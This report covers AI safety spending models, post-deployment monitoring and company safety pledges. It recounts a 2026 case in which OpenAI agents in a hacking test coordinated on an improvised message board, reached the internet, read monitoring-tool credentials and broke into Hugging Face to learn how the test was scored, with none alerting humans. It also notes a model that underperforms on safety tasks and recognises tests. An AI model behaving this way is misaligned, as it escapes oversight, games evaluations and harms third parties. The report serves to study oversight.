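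The group's most ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *View* likens it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Minimum compute shares are less ambitious and could start in one country.

Gan uses the group's assumptions to estimate how much extra safety compute could achieve. In the starting scenario, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, safety research gets 5 per cent of all compute, and there is a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Gan then lets a regulator move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than the equivalent of about two months of normal service. That would be enough to keep safety's share at nearly 15 per cent throughout. If the company does more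 of the safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. In a milder scenario, it falls from 25 to 14 per cent.

Extra compute brings diminishing returns in this model. Half of what safety researchers learn, such as findings from studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the compute they receive. Doubling safety compute therefore increases learning by about a fifth. Raising it from 5 per cent to a third of all compute, almost seven times as much, increases learning by about 80 per cent.

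These figures follow from a set of assumptions and are not a forecast. Gan assumed the shape of the returns, and set the productivity of safety research to match a judgement that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The limit on lost service is a policy choice. A regulator who thought a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe unacceptable would have to raise that limit or slow capability research as well.

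### Jones's cost-benefit model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) begins with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. This value measures how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

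At the same rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000, but it is a single payment to protect the rest of someone's life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of GDP, and over ten years it comes to about 12 per cent. The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it.

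Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that the 4 per cent may not have been the right amount.

To allow for how well the money works, Jones derives a condition for the best level of spending, at which the last dollar buys exactly as much as it costs:

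s / (1 − s) = e × d × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The remaining risk of extinction is d, and V is the value of a person's future life, measured in years of current consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for both e and d, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the best value of s is just under 1.8 per cent. Doubling either e or d roughly doubles s.

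Jones's full model adds diminishing returns and a part of the risk that spending cannot remove. In the main case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The table shows Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
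|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count too, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also finds that the best amount to spend is zero if the initial risk is only 0.1 per cent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case. When he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he chose, the best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

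But these percentages seem too high, even by Jones's valuation of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158 per cent of one year's GDP. Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60 per cent of one year's GDP, and this spending would remove only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of only one year.

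If the cost covers all ten years, the risk has to be ten times as high to give the same answer. A 10 per cent risk would then justify spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, and a 5 per cent risk would justify 8.3 per cent. A 1 per cent risk would justify nothing in the main case, where spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. It would justify some spending only if that share were at least about four-fifths.

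The case for very large spending therefore depends on the risk being well above 1 per cent or on the spending being more effective than Jones assumes. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. If those estimates are right for the next decade, spending several per cent of GDP a year could still be worthwhile.

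The simpler formula still supports some spending against a 1 per cent risk, but only because it assumes a value for effectiveness. Its 1.8 per cent comes to about $1,000 per person, or $100 a year for ten years. CAISI's regular budget is about 3 cents per American. But the spending in Jones's estimate covers anything that lowers the risk, not only research. Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of research removes, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

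### Is money the constraint?

Jones's model assumes that society can turn money into lower risk whenever it chooses. Critics of larger budgets doubt this, partly because the field has few trained researchers. If there aren't enough good people to hire, extra grants may only raise salaries or pay for weaker work.

But researchers can move into safety from other fields. In a 2025 call for proposals, the funder Coefficient Giving invited applications even from people who had "barely thought about" the topics, and said it had seen many researchers switch to safety and do impactful work. It gave no figures and has an interest in encouraging applicants. Still, most of the recent growth in safety papers at leading conferences came from people with no known link to a specialist safety funder. Companies can also transfer experienced technical people quickly, as Anthropic's staff moves show.

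A better test would be how many good proposals funders reject for lack of money. The Alignment Project has made roughly 60 grants, but no count of its applications is readily available. A count alone wouldn't be enough, because 1,000 weak applications wouldn't justify increasing the budget. Funders would need to publish how they scored the best proposals they turned down.

Access to frontier models is harder to buy. Companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so outsiders often can't examine how those models work or retrain them for experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's largest Alignment Project grants, at £1 million, are enough for theory and for many experiments on models with public weights. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, £1 million would rent about 75 chips for a year, whereas Anthropic's safety researchers may have tens of thousands. Even a much larger grant wouldn't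 oblige a company to open its models. Bengio and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to let external auditors examine a model's inner workings and retrain it, from the start of development.

Some critics expect low returns even where researchers and access are available. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, one commenter would give very little extra charitable money to compute-heavy experiments. The commenter argues that AI companies already run many of them, and that experiments on current models can't prepare anyone for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in capability after which earlier safety methods stop working.

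This is one person's opinion, and it is mainly an objection to one kind of research. A donor who accepted it could instead fund theory or subjects that companies neglect, such as the safety of many interacting AI systems. Even with diminishing returns, a small gain in knowledge may be well worth the cost if the risk is anywhere near the levels Gan assumes.

AI systems now do some of the research, which could make the shortage of people less important. But they may be better at some kinds of research than others. In *AI #194*, thezvi mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, safety will fall further behind unless companies give it more people or compute. If AI becomes good at safety research, compute, which money can buy, will matter more than the number of trained people. People would still have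 to check the results, particularly if the AI doing the research might be unsafe.

How soon the danger might arrive also affects what money can achieve. thezvi reports that Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", and that in Kokotajlo's main scenario AI rapidly improves itself in 2027. On that timescale, a new doctoral programme would produce its first graduates too late, and it would be most useful to reassign companies' existing experienced staff and chips to safety research. But thezvi also advises people to prepare for a world that still looks mostly normal in 2029. In that case, students who start training now could be doing useful research before the most dangerous systems exist.

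## How does monitoring after deployment work, and what has it caught?

Some faults appear only once a system is in use, however much a company spends on safety research. To catch one, someone has to notice a sign of it, judge how serious it is and tell a person who can act on it. In the best-documented failure of 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but staff misinterpreted the alerts.

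### From signal to action

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot on a language model that another company developed. The developer updates the model, and the chatbot starts telling about 20 patients a day that they can safely take ibuprofen with their blood thinners, a combination that raises the risk of serious bleeding. The pharmacy's chat logs contain evidence of the problem from the first day, and patients' symptoms soon provide more.

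Nobody notices the wrong answers until Thursday morning, when a patient with a long nosebleed calls a pharmacist and mentions the advice. The pharmacy's automatic filter missed them because it looks for abuse and talk of self-harm, and these answers are polite and confident. The pharmacist passes the case to a manager, who has to decide whether it is a single mistake or a pattern, a step specialists call triage. The manager searches the week's chats, finds about 60 similar answers and rates the problem as severe. If the pharmacy deleted its chats every night, the search would have found almost nothing.

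The manager then reports the problem but doesn't reach the right person at the developer until the following Monday. The pharmacy switches the chatbot off on Tuesday morning, eight days after the update, by which time about 160 patients have received the advice. If the pharmacist could have switched it off during Thursday's call, the number would have been about 60.

Most of the bad advice in this example therefore comes after detection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, treats this as a general weakness, because a warning may achieve nothing if the people who receive it have no authority to intervene. It adds that fixed limits on a system can prevent some harm that nobody has recognised. A chatbot that couldn't answer questions about combining drugs would have given none of this advice, though it would also have been less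 useful.

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) lists five abilities an institution needs: observing its systems, detecting harm, preserving evidence, notifying the people affected, and changing or withdrawing a system that fails. The pharmacy could observe its chatbot and preserve evidence, but it was slow to do the rest.

Other industries give some evidence that the whole chain can work. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows drugs after approval and can add a warning label or take a drug off the market. It also credits transport accident investigators with sharp falls in deaths, though only in high-income countries. But doctors can gather cases on an unchanged drug for years, while a developer may replace an AI model within months.

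### The three kinds of data

Stein and his co-authors sort the evidence into three kinds, and different organisations usually hold each one.

| Kind of data | Examples | Who usually holds it | What keeps it out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration and use | Which products contain a model; how much each industry or region uses it | The model's host, which may be its developer or a cloud company | Trade secrecy; customers' contracts |
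| Application use | What people ask a product to do; which tools it uses | The company that makes the product; often the host too | Users' privacy; trade secrecy |
| Impacts and incidents | Injuries, fraud, lost jobs, near-misses | Victims, hospitals, employers, police, regulators and journalists | Nobody may link the harm to AI, or report it |

The first kind would show that thousands of pharmacies had built chatbots on the same model, so one bad update could affect them all. The host can see this from its customers' accounts, but it has good commercial reasons not to publish it. Figures for each industry would show competitors where demand is growing and where nobody is selling yet. Governments can get a rougher picture from surveys, such as the US Census Bureau's questions to businesses about AI.

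In the example, the pharmacy holds the chats themselves. The host also processes them, but its customers expect it not to read them. Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, or work with anonymised summaries. But volunteers may differ from other users, and removing names doesn't always protect people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data.

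A hospital would see the third kind of data, a patient's internal bleeding, but might never learn that a chatbot had advised the patient. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes how this split affects medicine. Developers track whether a product's behaviour changes over time, while the organisations that adopt it monitor its safety in clinical work or how consumers use it. The paper supports extending monitoring to patients' long-term health, but warns that separate stores of data may prevent this.

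Stein and colleagues argue for linking the three kinds, because each can mislead without the others. Suppose patients report 40 dangerous answers from a health chatbot that has answered 80 million questions, and 10 from another that has answered 2 million. The second chatbot has fewer reports, but its rate is ten times as high, at 5 per million questions compared with 0.5. The reports come from patients and the question totals from the companies, so nobody can calculate these rates unless the companies share their figures.

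Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are harder to monitor. Many users reach these models through a cloud company, which can collect the same data as any other host. But when someone runs a model on their own machine, no outside host can collect that data, and the developer may not know about the user. Building an identifiable pattern into a model's outputs can partly help by letting investigators trace them. Ziosi and colleagues say this technique still needs research, including on how to balance tracing with privacy.

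Their 2026 review finds that access to data has improved only a little since Stein and his co-authors wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI have released broad, anonymised statistics on how people use their models. Most other knowledge of where companies use AI still comes from surveys, public registers and voluntary reports. Product logs are inconsistent, and public incident databases can't easily exchange records.

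### Instruments and their blind spots

The most common method is automated review of usage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, companies arrange it in layers. Fast filters check user messages and model answers in real time. Slower, more expensive checks then examine the conversations that the filters flagged, and other checks periodically search stored logs for problems that don't show up in any single conversation.

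The layers are necessary because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If a second check catches 90 per cent of the dangerous conversations it sees and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, 81 correct alarms and about 100 false ones remain. Human reviewers can manage 181 cases, but the system has missed 19 dangerous conversations. In practice it may miss more, because the second check is likely to overlook some of the same things as the first.

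False alarms also cause harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese open-weight model, the type that is hardest to monitor, on its own computers.

AI agents need a different kind of review because the risk lies in what they do over hours or days rather than in any single answer. A monitor can read the log of an agent's actions, the tools it uses and its chain of thought. But a monitor that reads one agent's log at a time can miss a harmful plan, because each action may look harmless and the plan may be spread across many agents. Sidhu and colleagues add that agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to trace an incident afterwards. The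 chain of thought is useful only if the model still writes it in full when observed, which Astra did not do.

Some companies publish threat reports about criminals or state-backed groups that misused their models and how the companies responded. These can help other companies recognise the same groups. But each company chooses which cases to include and can include only those it caught. If a report describes twice as many cases as the last one, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become better at finding it. Other criminals can also learn from detailed reports, and Stein and colleagues give this as a reason to control how such information is shared.

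Reports from people remain important even where automated monitoring is extensive. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3 per cent and automated monitors reported the rest. Many of these incidents were probably ordinary service failures. The human share could well be higher for harms such as bad medical advice, because the software keeps running normally. But people can report only what they notice, and a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejects may not know the employer used one.

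Public databases collect AI incidents from across the industry. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds them by scanning reputable news media, while the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository also accept public submissions. All three are biased towards incidents that attract attention, so a single story about a famous company may generate more entries than a widespread fault in an obscure product.

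Incident databases also count different things. The OECD defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near-misses. If an agent gets out of its test environment and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else, the AI Incident Database's definition may cover it, but the OECD's probably doesn't. Researchers also disagree on whether an attack by hundreds of agents is one incident or hundreds. A trend in any database therefore depends partly on its rules. Mature high-risk industries collect reports of near-misses systematically, because a near-miss can expose a fault before anyone is hurt. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for this.

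Researchers can also keep testing a model after its release. In the pharmacy example, a daily set of questions about dangerous drug combinations might have exposed the bad update on Monday. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* compares such checks to hospitals' routine quality control of imaging equipment. Repeated tests are good at detecting changes in what testers already measure, but poor at finding rare faults. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 test questions have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault, while millions of customers will encounter it hundreds of times. The tests are even less reliable when models can recognise them, as Astra often could.

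### Why use inside a company matters

Customers who get a strange answer from a model can complain, post it online or tell a journalist. When a company uses a model it built only internally, there are no such outside reports, and only its own staff monitor the model, using the company's tools. The internal version may also be more capable than any model on sale, have fewer safeguards and run close to the company's most sensitive systems.

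All of this was true at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents were taking a test of hacking ability. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

Many definitions of monitoring exclude training and testing. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, restrict the term to systems in production. That is sensible for a hospital that buys a finished product, but for frontier developers it would exclude the most serious incidents of 2026. An agent that gets onto the internet during a test can do as much damage as one that a customer is using.

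### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first chance to around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with others. The team also saw that agents had internet access they should not have had.

On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Another alert followed on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. Responders found that the service had been compromised, took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the weakness. OpenAI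 resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the public internet.

On both dates, the tools directed people to the relevant activity. Responders then failed at triage because they treated the agents' activity mainly as a software fault, when it was also evidence of how the models behaved. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents' messages to each other mattered. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The signals look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Still, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) rightly describes the problem as a failure to act as well as to notice.

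OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test when agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face found the attack with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts security data to separate real signals from everyday noise. The system connected several signals and flagged the intrusion. AI agents then helped staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days it would normally have taken.

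The date of detection is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, in which the last recorded action was on 13 July. That would put detection on about Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The system may have flagged the attack on Saturday and staff may have responded on Monday. That would explain why Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

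Hugging Face told the public and the police about the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's security tool alerted staff to agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. Each company had only part of the evidence, so they identified the attacker only after comparing their records.

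In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later technical report shows that this gave OpenAI too much credit, because the alert on 19 July concerned separate activity that played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and nobody at first connected the two. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to discover the attack.

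| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees the message board, about 26 May | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 55 |
| First security alert, 27 June | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July | OpenAI's decisive alert, 19 July | 11 |
| Agents breach production systems, 11 July | Hugging Face publishes, 16 July | 5 |
| Agents breach production systems, 11 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 |
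| Agents breach production systems, 11 July | OpenAI publishes, 21 July | 10 |
| Agents breach production systems, 11 July | OpenAI's technical report, 26 August | 46 |

Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it discovered its involvement and told the public a day later, so almost all of its delay came before that discovery.

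OpenAI already had a tool that might have helped, an automatic reviewer in its commercial products that checks what agents do. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records of the attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised across all of OpenAI's research, or whether staff would have responded better to its alarms than to the one on 27 June. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to its research systems.

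The monitoring tools were also at risk. Axios reports that agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't appear to have found that the agents used these credentials to stop the tool from detecting their activity. But a capable agent could try, so a company needs some monitoring that its agents can't access.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. At most six considered alerting a human and none did, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). This matters for plans to have AI systems monitor each other. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the broadcaster that he had expected some agents to report the others.

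Much of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, carried out the review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agents' transcripts, including the chains of thought. According to the review, which corrected the first explanation of the attack, agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The review did not cover the agents' break-in at OpenAI, which some researchers consider more worrying. One of the three reviewers, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" because they relied so heavily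 on AI to read the records.

### Other incidents of 2026

After the attack, other companies disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest case dated from April, so it took between 91 and 120 days to become public. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that Anthropic found at least some of the cases by reviewing old tests rather than through an alert at the time. It isn't clear when the three organisations learned of the breaches. Meta made a similar disclosure.

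An incident involving Australia's Medicare portal seems to have taken almost as long to come to light. Its two key dates, 18 June and 10 September, are 84 days apart. There is no clear public account of who found it, so it is unclear whether monitoring caught it late or an outsider had to step in.

There are probably many smaller cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. The law requires companies to report only the most serious incidents, so in most cases they decide what to disclose.

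Outside researchers have found one case that OpenAI had not disclosed. According to WYSO, another group of agents, probably separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, got onto the open internet starting in May. They posted comments on a German website and used it as a message board. The researchers' findings became public in early September, at least three months after the activity began. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to have known about it, and OpenAI did not answer the broadcaster's questions. The researchers could find these agents because the agents had written on a public website, but outsiders cannot see agents that stay inside a company's own network.

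## What monitoring have companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Frontier developers have signed voluntary pledges since 2023, and most have published safety frameworks. They have usually kept promises that were easy to keep, such as describing what a new model can do, but have been less reliable about promises that would slow them down or let outsiders see how they work. Several have weakened or dropped a promise to pause development if a model became too dangerous.

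### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

The White House obtained the first pledges in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments on product safety, security and public trust. On research, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research" and protecting privacy and children.

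None of the eight commitments plainly required a company to monitor its models in use. The closest were promises to share information about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to bypass safeguards, to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and to publish reports on what models can and can't do. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it left out GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies complied.

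The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter. The companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits set in advance. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. No official body checks whether they comply, but anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counted twelve published frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories still had none ten months after the deadline.

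The G7 group of large economies has a code of conduct for AI developers. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental research body, has published organisations' own accounts of how they follow it. These accounts can reveal very little. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, one organisation answered "yes" to a question about using incident reports to identify risks. It also listed some of the things it measures, including the "frequency of flagged outputs", but gave no figures, so readers can't tell whether that frequency is rising.

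At the India summit in February 2026, companies pledged to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Usage statistics can help economists study jobs and skills, but they are unlikely to show that a model is dangerous.

In August 2026, the US government and the leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders can't check whether companies follow it. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that it exempts open-weight models and encourages companies to share a model with the government only when it is nearly ready for release. Once a company has shared a model, its own employees reportedly can't use it. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, pointed out that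 companies might then use earlier, less safe versions internally. If so, the review would make internal use riskier, and the worst incidents of 2026 began with internal use.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and whether they act as intended, both while it trains them and once they are in use. Covering training is an important advance on the 2023 pledges, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

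The companies also agreed to three layers of checking. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee receives reports from both. The committee must make sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide what it tests. The auditors report to the board committee, and nothing in the quoted text requires a company to publish their findings.

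### What safety frameworks promise after release

Safety frameworks are more specific than the joint pledges because each company writes its own. They mostly cover what happens before a release, but a company may also need to retest a model afterwards. A released model can become more dangerous without retraining, because users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. If a test shows it has crossed a danger threshold, the company should add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it.

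Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared specify when or how often the company will test its models. Only seven say that testers will try to draw out everything a model can do. Without that effort, testers may miss the same ability each time they repeat the tests. All twelve contain some safeguards on use and some form of oversight, though METR describes the oversight provisions as intentions.

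In nine frameworks, companies said they would hold back a model if its safeguards weren't ready, and in eight they said they would stop developing one. The wording varied in strength. Meta said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. xAI committed to very little, because its framework listed thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

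### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Early versions said Anthropic would pause training a more capable model if the company didn't have the safeguards the policy required. METR's comparison, which used version 2.2, still listed Anthropic among the eight companies that would stop development.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now plans to delay a dangerous model only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. It has not said how large the lead must be, and it judges for itself whether it has one.

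Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic intends outsiders to judge it by these goals but doesn't treat them as binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains what Anthropic's models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Outside experts review some of these reports.

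Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. If it stopped while others continued, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would have less chance to study the most capable models. It also said that tests often can't show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. One company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards in the old policy, such as protecting a model from theft by a powerful state, without government help.

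Critics reply that a promise to pause was meant for exactly these conditions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, accused companies of "moving the goalposts". The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause.

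Anthropic's concern about competitors is reasonable, but competition was already intense when it made the promise. The new condition will also seldom apply, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic delayed its next model's training in late 2026 although no promise required it to, which shows it is still willing to slow down. But outsiders can no longer tell from the policy when it will.

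### Do the Risk Reports stand up to review?

Anthropic has published Risk Reports and let outsiders criticise them. Its February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Its criticism was that Anthropic's evidence wasn't strong enough to show that the risk was very low, which doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

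Much of the evidence was also secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the report relied substantially on Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability, its internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey on how its staff used the model. Anthropic gave METR some of this material, but readers got only a summary. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the rest.

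The reviews also take time. METR published its first review on 8 May, more than two months after the end of February. It reviewed the August report in two parts, on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic had already launched a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, the same day METR published a summary of its own tests on that model. An outside review can improve the next Risk Report but may come too late to affect the next model's release.

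Anthropic has so far kept its promise to publish these reports and has accepted public disagreement from its reviewer. Its old promise required it to stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough, while the reports only require it to explain its reasoning. Anthropic did not have to change anything when METR found that reasoning inadequate.

### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, gives three reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. Some of the worst risks come from models that only the company uses. Other risks depend on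 the company's practices, such as whether it monitors every use of a model and how staff respond to alerts. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Apollo stood to benefit from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the record of the Hugging Face attack supports the argument. OpenAI's staff misinterpreted the alerts its tools raised, and no test of the finished model would have revealed that failure.

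Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside teams "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, warned that such access would remain "company-controlled" until the terms were firm and public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plans more broadly because he thought a few powerful companies in one country would end up writing the rules for everyone.

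### What METR can do at Anthropic

Anthropic appointed METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.

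Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. This is an important protection because METR could publicly object if a company used a confidentiality claim to hide an embarrassing finding. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

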